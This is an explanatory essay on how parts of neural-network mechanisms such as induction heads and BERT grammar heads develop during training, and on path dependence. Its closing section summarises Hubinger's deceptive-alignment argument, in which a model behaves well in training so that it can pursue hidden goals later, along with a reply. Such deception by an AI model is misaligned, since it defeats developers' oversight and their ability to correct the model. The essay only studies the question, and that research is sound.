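The shape of the loss curve then shows whether the remaining steps depend on one another. Steps that are useful only in combination develop like the paired weights in a linear network, where the loss stays flat for a while and then drops. If only one independent piece is left to learn, the loss falls smoothly from the start. Step 3 appears in two halves in the table because it is needed for both matching and copying.

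| Steps clamped | Loss while the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4 and the matching half of 3 | Smooth fall |
| 5 and the copying half of 3 | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 5 and the copying half of 3 | Nearly smooth fall |

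Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 and half of step 3) and copying (step 5 and the other half of step 3). Earlier work had often suggested the first two but tended to treat copying as easy. The clamps are imperfect substitutes for learned parts. For example, clamping the first layer also separates information that the second layer would normally have to disentangle.

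The second row matters most for the missing-part argument. Researchers usually date a previous-token head by its attention pattern, but a perfect pattern from the start made little difference to when the induction circuit formed. The circuit also depends on what the head copies and whether the second layer can read it. When Singh and colleagues gave a network a fully trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both came from the same random seed. Each run seems to store the copied information in a different part of the residual stream. A network can therefore contain a working previous-token head that its induction heads can't yet use.

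How fast each part develops also depends on the data. The network took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when there were more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying, but not matching, when there were more labels. The parts of the same mechanism could therefore finish developing in different orders on different data, so an unexpected order would not be evidence against that mechanism.

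In an ordinary training run, the parts may also seem to appear all at once. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training, replaced an induction head's attention pattern with a perfect one, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying emerged suddenly, although in the clamping experiment, where matching already worked, it developed smoothly. If every part improves in the same short period, there may be no checkpoint that has the behaviour but lacks the part, and the missing-part argument needs such a checkpoint.

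### Which stages are really needed?

In the finished circuit, the previous-token head acts before the induction head. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite order during training.

One experiment used text generated from the frequencies of character pairs in Shakespeare, except that within each sequence, certain trigger characters were always followed by the same character. That character was chosen afresh for each sequence, so "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "k" in another. A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The two-layer model's high scores are therefore unlikely to come from a one-layer solution, whatever the learning order.

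To track the parts separately, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network until its induction circuit consisted of three matrices. One directs the previous-token head, one matches the current character with earlier ones, and an output matrix turns the retrieved character into a prediction. They then froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations. While the output matrix was frozen, the other two learned nothing, but the output matrix could learn the right associations by itself, with attention still spread evenly over the text. The matching matrix was also easier to learn without the previous-token matrix than the previous-token matrix was without the matching matrix, though training the two together helped.

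These experiments show that training could not build this network's attention patterns first and its output matrix afterwards. They also show that "prerequisite" can mean two things. The finished circuit needs all three matrices to work, but the other two cannot be learned without the output matrix. Only the second kind of dependence determines what has to come first in training.

A network can learn to match characters before it has a focused previous-token head. A first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly still passes on a little information about the previous character, mixed with information about all the others. Averaged over many examples, this weak signal is enough to train the matching step. A researcher looking for a focused previous-token head would find none, even though the network was already learning from an unfocused head.

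A regular learning order can also include stages that the network doesn't need. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences made up of two or three different tokens, where the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each sequence has its own probabilities, as in the task of Varre and colleagues. The network first predicted all tokens equally often, then used the frequency of single tokens in the sequence, and finally used the frequency of pairs.

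A network does not need to learn to count single tokens before it can learn to count pairs. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the training data so that single-token frequencies were no help. For example, if each of two tokens is followed by itself 90% of the time, both are equally common overall, but the current token is still a good predictor of the next. Networks trained on such data learned to use pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Edelman and colleagues think the single-token stage may even delay the final solution. They contrast this with the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues, where simpler terms help a network find more complicated ones.

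Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, examined another apparent stepping stone. The task resembles the one with handwritten characters, but each sequence contains eight labeled items, and there are 32 possible labels. The network first learned to name one of the labels in the sequence, which raises the expected accuracy from about 3% to 12.5% if all eight are different. Over the same period, it began to attend to labels in general. The two attention patterns of an induction circuit appeared only later, just as accuracy jumped. This order was the same for all six random seeds.

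Reddy then built a much smaller model with just three adjustable numbers for attention: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching, and one for attending to labels in general. With the last number fixed at zero, the model could not prefer labels to items as the full network had, but the induction circuit still formed just as abruptly. This rules out the hypothesis that attention to labels leads to the induction head, at least in the small model. The result alone does not rule out the hypothesis that learning to name a label from the sequence leads to it.

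Seeing the same order in six seeds would have persuaded many people that the earlier stage was necessary. Reddy and Edelman and colleagues had to remove the earlier stage and observe the result to rule this out, because records of ordinary training would not have been enough.

### Induction heads before previous-token heads in OLMo 1B

Xu dated several kinds of attention head in billion-parameter language models, and at first sight the dates for OLMo 1B contradict the standard account of induction:

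| Milestone | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 23 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 117 billion |

The standard circuit needs previous-token heads. If these heads really appeared 94 billion tokens later, the missing-part argument would rule out that circuit at the 23-billion-token checkpoint.

But the table shows only that there were fewer than 30 previous-token heads at 23 billion tokens, not that there were none, and one may be enough for an induction head to work. In the small transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and any one of them alone could lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

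The number 30 also has no special connection with what OLMo needs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, found only nine heads in the finished model that were mainly previous-token heads and passed a stricter threshold. Removing these nine reduced accuracy on the induction task from 1% (20 correct answers out of 2,000) to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The starting accuracy was very low, but Pythia 1B gave the same result from a higher start, falling from 4.05% to zero. These experiments support the claim that induction depends on previous-token heads, but only in the finished models.

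Even if a network has enough previous-token heads, they may be in layers too late to help an induction head, which can use information only from earlier layers. If the first layer is numbered 0, OLMo's three final induction heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, but its strongest previous-token head is in layer 11. That head could help the induction head in layer 12 but not the other two. For the induction head in layer 2, a useful milestone would be the appearance of the first previous-token head in layer 0 or 1, rather than a count across the whole network.

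Other dates from Xu make the apparent reversal even less convincing. The companion paper reports that both kinds of circuit formed within the first 2.1% of training in all three models. OLMo trained on 3,048 billion tokens, so it had previous-token heads by 64 billion at the latest, well before the milestone of 30. This doesn't settle whether it had one early enough, because one of the final induction heads had already passed its threshold at 2 billion tokens, the first available checkpoint, and a second had by 10 billion.

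In the other two models, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether induction heads or previous-token heads came first. Pythia 1B had reached the milestones for three induction heads and 30 previous-token heads by about 6 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint Xu examined was at 1.1 billion. OLMoE had reached both by its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

Averages can mislead in the same way as counts. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu recorded when each head's output began to vary strongly with the text, a sign that the head was doing specialised work. The average was step 840 for five induction heads and step 1,556 for nine previous-token heads, but the earliest head of each kind reached this point at step 800. The first previous-token head therefore did not come too late to be needed, though most of the nine may have.

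### When is a part weak enough to count as missing?

Even the first previous-token head to pass a threshold may do so too late to settle the question, because a part can be useful before it passes. Suppose that two parts each have a strength between 0 and 1, and that a behaviour's score is the product of the two strengths, so the behaviour is impossible without both parts. Suppose also that the parts grow at the same rate, and that researchers count a part as present at 0.5 and the behaviour as present at 0.2. The behaviour passes its threshold when each part is at about 0.45, so the researchers will record it as arriving before both of the parts it requires.

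In this example, it is safer to ask whether a part is too weak to account for the behaviour than whether it has passed a threshold. Neither strength can exceed 1, so the score can't be higher than the strength of the weaker part. If a part has a strength of 0.05 and the behaviour has a score of 0.2, this mechanism can't be responsible for the behaviour at that checkpoint, even though the part is not completely absent.

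Real networks also contain weak or partial versions of a part. In Bietti and colleagues' network, the previous-token head learned to work at early positions much sooner than at late ones. They think this is because the head only has to mark the first time each trigger occurs, which is usually near the beginning of the text. A test averaged over all positions would give the head a low score even when it was already doing much of its job.

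Edelman and colleagues found a less obvious partial version. Shortly before their network learned to use pairs, its first layer attended more to tokens an odd number of places back (one, three, five and so on). Only the previous token, one place back, helps in the final solution. Their analysis of a simpler model had predicted this pattern, so it is good evidence about the route training took. But someone who expected a previous-token head to ignore all other positions might miss the partly formed head at this stage.

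Nobody has a formula for how much induction a weak previous-token head could support in OLMo. Researchers could instead remove the information about previous tokens at an early checkpoint, whichever heads supply it, and see whether the induction heads still attend to the right place. If they do, the standard circuit is not necessary at that checkpoint. It helps to define the prerequisite as the information itself, because a network with no previous-token head could still have a substitute, such as several heads that each supply a little of the information. Showing that the network has no information about which token came before would rule out such substitutes, but it is harder to do.

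Removing only the most obvious head would not be enough. In Singh and colleagues' trained networks, removing any one second-layer head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered performance by only about one percentage point. The other heads together could make up for its loss.

### Could training have built the part in time?

The time argument works best on artificial tasks where researchers know how hard a function is to learn. Suppose a network learns the product of six out of 1,000 random inputs in a million steps, far fewer than the 10^15 that Abbe and colleagues' conjecture gives for learning it directly. The network then almost certainly did not find all six inputs together using fresh random examples. The short training time doesn't rule out a mechanism that multiplies all six, though, because the network could have learned it in stages, for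 example if the training target also contained the product of the first three.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied such products, called parities, in theory and in experiments in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The correct answer in a parity task is the product of k out of n random signs.

The problem is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than a random one. If the answer is x1x2x3, the guess x1x2x4 has two of the three inputs right but agrees with the answer only half the time. As a result, learners that rely on noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need a number of computational steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k.

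Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that many kinds of network could learn small parities. They gave the networks 10, 20 or 30 inputs and trained them to compute the product of two, three or four of those inputs. With a suitable learning rate, each of their main set-ups succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of the training, then rose suddenly.

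One explanation would be that gradient descent "stumbles in the dark" until it happens to hit the right combination. Barak and colleagues give four reasons to reject this:

- **Learning time depended on k.** Random starting weights do not favour products of only a few inputs, so a blind search through possible weights should take a time that grows exponentially with n.
- **No run got lucky early.** If every step had the same small chance of success, about 7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. In a million runs, that would be about 67,000. Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start.
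- **The starting weights mattered more than the examples.** Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different random examples.
- **Larger problems became disproportionately harder.** The power law that described small problems got worse as n increased, which would not happen in a random search through the possible combinations.

Another explanation, based on their theory, is that the network makes steady progress that accuracy and loss don't reveal. From the beginning, the average gradient is slightly different for the inputs that matter than for the others, and training amplifies this difference step by step. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of training.

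This result rules out a learning process rather than a mechanism. A network that found the right inputs by luck and one that found them gradually could end up multiplying the same inputs in the same way. The evidence also came from the distribution of learning times over many runs, and a single record of which skill came first would not have been enough.

Hidden progress also makes the time argument harder to use. The argument starts from a checkpoint where the network has made no progress towards learning a part, but a network whose accuracy is still at chance may have almost learned it. If such a network learns a parity 100 steps later, it has not violated any lower bound, because it made most of its progress before the checkpoint. To establish that the network had made no progress by then, researchers would have to look at its weights or gradients as well as its accuracy.

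It is also risky to assume that parts must develop one at a time, because training can build two parts together even when each is useless without the other. Barak and colleagues give an example of a task that a network can't learn when its layers train one after another, but can learn when they all train together. The steps of an induction circuit also develop, even though they are useful mainly in combination.

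The lower bound depends on the data and the learner. The signs in these tasks are independent and random, but other researchers have shown that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs follow a more helpful distribution. An ordinary algebraic method can also solve parities quickly if the answers contain no errors. Real text is full of regularities that could help a network learn in stages, so a bound for random signs doesn't give a minimum learning time for a part of a language model. Without such a minimum, a part's surprisingly early appearance doesn't rule it out, but is a reason to look for a faster way the network could have learned it.

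## If the order of learning is changed, does the finished mechanism change?

When researchers change the order in which networks learn, speed or test scores usually change. Only some of these experiments give evidence that the finished mechanism changed too. A network's path dependence is how much the finished network depends on the route training took, and it largely determines how useful a learning order can be.

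### Why the route has to matter

Suppose half of training runs learn skill X before skill Y, and the other half learn Y first. Every run ends with either mechanism A or mechanism B. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Runs that end with A after learning X first | Runs that end with A after learning Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes lead to the same mix | 80% | 80% |
| The routes lead to different mixes | 95% | 20% |

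In the first case, a researcher who knows these figures is 80% confident in A, and seeing the checkpoints doesn't change that. In the second, the researcher starts at 57.5% and moves to 95% or 20% after seeing which skill the network learned first.

The order can be useful evidence about the mechanism without influencing it. A network's random starting weights might cause it to learn X first and also lead it to mechanism A. If researchers forced that network to learn Y first, it would still end up with A. Comparing seeds that naturally learn in different orders therefore can't show whether the order itself matters. To find out, researchers have to change the order and keep everything else the same.

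It is hard to isolate the effect of learning order. If an experiment adds new data or changes the objective, two networks might differ because they learned different things, even if there were no path dependence.

### Grammar heads in BERT

BERT is a masked language model, so it predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some attention heads in trained BERT models specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link the object "nests" to its verb, "builds", and another may link it to its adjective, "ugly". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure and ask whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

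Other researchers had already removed such heads from a finished model and found that this did more damage than removing other heads. Saphra, who co-wrote the BERT study, explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* why this doesn't prove that the finished model uses the heads for anything helpful. They may have been useful only early in training, but the rest of the network may have become so entangled with them that it breaks when they are removed. Conversely, a part that looks useless in the finished network may have been needed for the network to reach that state, as webbing for gliding can evolve before wings.

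Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds and gave each checkpoint two scores. For the structure score, they found the attention head that best detected each grammatical relation and counted how often these heads attended most strongly to the right word. The grammar score was the model's accuracy on the same 67 kinds of sentence contrast that Choshen and colleagues used.

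In all three runs, the structure score rose sharply around step 20,000, and the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The grammar score began to rise sharply just after the structure score peaked.

However, across 25 finished BERT models that another team had trained with different seeds, the structure score had no significant correlation with either the loss or the grammar score. Saphra suggests that the differences between seeds may be too small to affect behaviour. If all 25 models have enough of the structure, comparing them can't show how well a model would handle grammar without it.

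### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test this, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table shows results averaged over three seeds. The loss columns give the prediction loss only.

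| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar score at step 100,000 | Grammar score at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Promoting the structure made both it and the rise in grammar appear earlier. Suppressing it throughout training prevented both sharp rises. This is much better evidence that the rise in grammar depends on the structure than the original sequence was, for the same reason that clamping was more informative than ordinary checkpoints in the work on induction heads.

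The dependence is only partial, though. The suppressed models still scored above the 50% that guessing would give on grammar, so they handled some contrasts, and Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues think the models found other ways to represent these contrasts. The penalty also probably discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically related words are often close together. The researchers accept that the true prerequisite may be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

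The suppressed models seem to have learned a different strategy. Their loss began to drop sharply at about step 6,000, well before the usual structure appears. They improved first at predicting words from long stretches of text and relied less on the nearest words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that these models used what a passage was about more than its grammar, and that the two strategies normally compete.

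Permanent suppression changed the mechanism, but this is weak evidence about path dependence because the penalty was still there at the end of training. The models from which the researchers removed the penalty partway through are a better test, because from then on they had the same objective as an ordinary BERT model and differed only in their history.

The result depended on the timing of the release:

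- **After 3,000 steps**, before the other strategy had taken hold, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual.
- **During the switch to the other strategy**, the models ended up worse on every measure than those released earlier or later.
- **After the switch**, the sharp rise in the structure score never came, and the models predicted text less well than ordinary ones.

A few thousand steps early in training therefore determined whether these heads formed in the usual way. This is good evidence of path dependence in part of the network, at least over the period studied. The main comparison was at step 100,000, so the late-released models might have caught up with much longer training.

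At step 100,000, the models released from suppression after 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than ordinary models, but this benefit had disappeared by step 300,000. By then, their internal representations were also about as similar to an ordinary model's as two ordinary models' are to each other. Their predictions still differed from an ordinary model's by more than two ordinary models' predictions differ from each other, so the early change still had some effect on their behaviour. But they developed the usual grammar heads, and there is no sign that they ended up with a different mechanism.

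### Showing the components next to the combination

In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) changed the order of examples within each training sequence, not the order of the sequences themselves. Their networks had to compute the remainder when b^(a^x) is divided by 59.

A smaller version with 7 in place of 59 shows how this works. If a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, then a^x is 9. Replacing the exponent 9 with 3, its remainder after division by 6, doesn't change the answer. Then 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A network that combines the two components would first compute the 3, then use it to compute the 6.

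The network is not given a or b and has to infer them from the examples. Each sequence contains 24 pairs of a number x and an answer. In the curriculum version, the first pairs show a^x, the next show b^x, and the last show the combination. In the plain version, examples of the combination appear in separate sequences from examples of a^x and b^x.

Both kinds of network became accurate, but apparently by different methods. The curriculum networks could often answer the first combination question in a sequence without having seen a combined example, even for pairs of a and b that had never occurred together in training. Simple classifiers could read the intermediate result from the curriculum networks' middle layers, but worked much less well on the plain networks.

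Lee and colleagues also tested the curriculum networks by showing them component examples for one pair of numbers, then asking combination questions about a different pair. Networks trained with 10, 10 and 4 examples of the three kinds kept failing, so they must have relied on the components. Networks trained with 4, 4 and 16 examples improved slightly as they saw more combined examples. They seem to have partly combined the components and partly inferred the answer directly from combined examples.

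The learning order differed as well:

| Examples of a^x, b^x and the combination | What the network learned first | Apparent method at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 4 | The components | Mostly combining the components |
| 4, 4, 16 | The combination, given enough combined examples | A mixture of both methods |

In the second design, the network could not answer without any combined examples until shortly after it had learned the components. Before that, its activity showed little sign of the intermediate result. A researcher who saw only the order would have been right to suspect that this network could solve the task without using the components.

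A link like this between order and mechanism would make the order useful evidence, but the number of examples of each kind could have caused both. The experiment shows that the data affect the mechanism, not that the learning order does, because nobody forced a network to learn the components first while leaving its sequences unchanged. Lee and colleagues also describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational, because it comes from reading the networks' activity without altering it. The test with mismatched pairs is stronger, but it shows which examples the network relies on, not how it processes them.

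### The same text in a different order

A cleaner way to test path dependence is to train two networks on the same text and change only the order in which they see it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Should Data Teach?* with two language models of about 1.5 billion parameters, which started from the same weights and trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

The researchers wanted one model to form its induction circuit early. They divided the circuit into binding, matching and transport, which are close to the previous-token, matching and copying subcircuits that Singh and colleagues identified. They used a smaller model to estimate which pieces of text did most to develop binding and matching. The reordered model was trained first on text useful for both, then on text useful for matching alone. This phase took up the first 1.2 billion tokens. For the ordinary model, the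 same pieces were scattered throughout training.

The early phase had a lasting effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better). At 100 billion tokens, perplexity was 12.50 for the reordered model and 12.56 for the ordinary one, a difference of 0.4%. By 82 billion tokens, the reordered model's perplexity was already lower than the ordinary model's final perplexity.

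Only one run of each kind was this long, so part of such a small gap could be chance. In three pairs of shorter runs with different starting weights, the reordered model was ahead by 1.0% to 1.6% at 3 billion tokens, which is fairly convincing evidence of an early advantage.

To see whether the circuit itself differed, Chen, Cheng and colleagues followed 272 prediction problems taken from ordinary text. They counted the cases where the passage contained the information the model needed but the model had no working way to retrieve it.

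| Training tokens | Failures in the ordinary model | Failures in the reordered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 37 | 50 |
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0 |

The reordered model started slightly worse and then improved faster, but both models had a working circuit by 1.2 billion tokens. The reordered model was also ahead on a direct measure of matching early in training, but not at the end. Changing the order affected speed and score, but there was no evidence that it changed the finished mechanism. The study wasn't designed to compare the two final circuits part by part, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

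The advantage outlasted the difference in the circuit, which is a little surprising. An early circuit may help a model learn other things. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on the same text in different orders, then taught both the same facts and when to use them. The model with the early circuit phase learned the facts better. In a final test with paired questions, it answered both correctly in 5.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for the other model. Both scores are low, but they suggest that the order of early training can affect later learning even after the second model has caught up on the circuit.

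The exact sequence within the early phase mattered less. In a 160-million-parameter model, training on binding and matching together before matching alone gave a perplexity of 7.67, and the reverse order gave 7.70. On web text the reverse order was slightly better. These figures come from single runs.

### Logic first, with a similar order of skills

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, made a bigger change to the start of training. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. They then replaced its embeddings and output table and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared this model with others that started on bracket-matching languages, on simple algorithms such as sorting, or directly on the web text.

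The logic model averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 of the simpler tasks that Liu and colleagues had developed, compared with 77.3% for the model trained without a warm-up. Its perplexity on web text was only 1% lower, so most of the benefit was in particular skills.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the order in which the models learned these tasks, using the same rank correlation as Liu and colleagues.

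| Models compared | Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up and logic | 14 | 0.80 |
| No warm-up and brackets | 14 | 0.80 |
| No warm-up and algorithms | 10 | 0.77 |
| Brackets and logic | 15 | 0.56 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 11 | 0.77 |
| Algorithms and logic | 13 | 0.90 |

Starting with logic left the order of skills roughly unchanged. The order had a correlation of 0.80 with the ordinary model's, almost the same as the average of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found between models from different families. With so few tasks, the differences between rows are not very reliable.

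The models' internal activity differed more. The logic model's middle layers resembled the ordinary model's less than the other warmed-up models' did, and its activity was concentrated in fewer independent directions. When Cheng and colleagues set 40% of the weights to zero, the logic model lost 14.4% of its original accuracy on the tasks, compared with 24.7% for the model without a warm-up.

If these differences reflect different mechanisms, two networks can learn skills in much the same order and still work differently inside. But the measurements describe the overall shape of the activity, which could differ between networks that carry out the same algorithm, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare circuits. The 100-billion-token results also come from one run per warm-up, although the similarity patterns between layers were stable across three seeds in 10-billion-token runs.

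The logic model also received 2.5 billion tokens that the ordinary model did not, so any change in its mechanism might come from the extra data rather than from the order of training. Giving another model the same logic problems at the end of training, or mixed in with the web text, would help to separate these two causes.

### Goals and understanding in the deceptive alignment argument

Path dependence also matters in an argument about AI safety. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. During training, it behaves the same as a model that really shares its developers' goals. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked whether training would produce the first kind of model or the second.

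If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters. If a model acquires accurate goals before it understands that it is in training, deception would not improve its performance, so gradient descent would not favour it. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the intended goal is complex, because early progress comes mostly from understanding the world. If understanding comes first, deception becomes one of the possible outcomes. If path dependence is low, training ends in the simplest solution whatever the model learned first, so any argument about deception has to be about which solution is simplest. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

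Wheaton replies in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the story depends on four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. Wheaton expects developers to pretrain models and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. Under that plan, a model might understand what people want before it has goals of its own, which would be a different starting point from Hubinger's.

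The experiments on grammar, arithmetic and text prediction can't settle this, because they didn't measure goals. A direct test would track a model's goals and its knowledge of its own training across checkpoints, then change which develops first.
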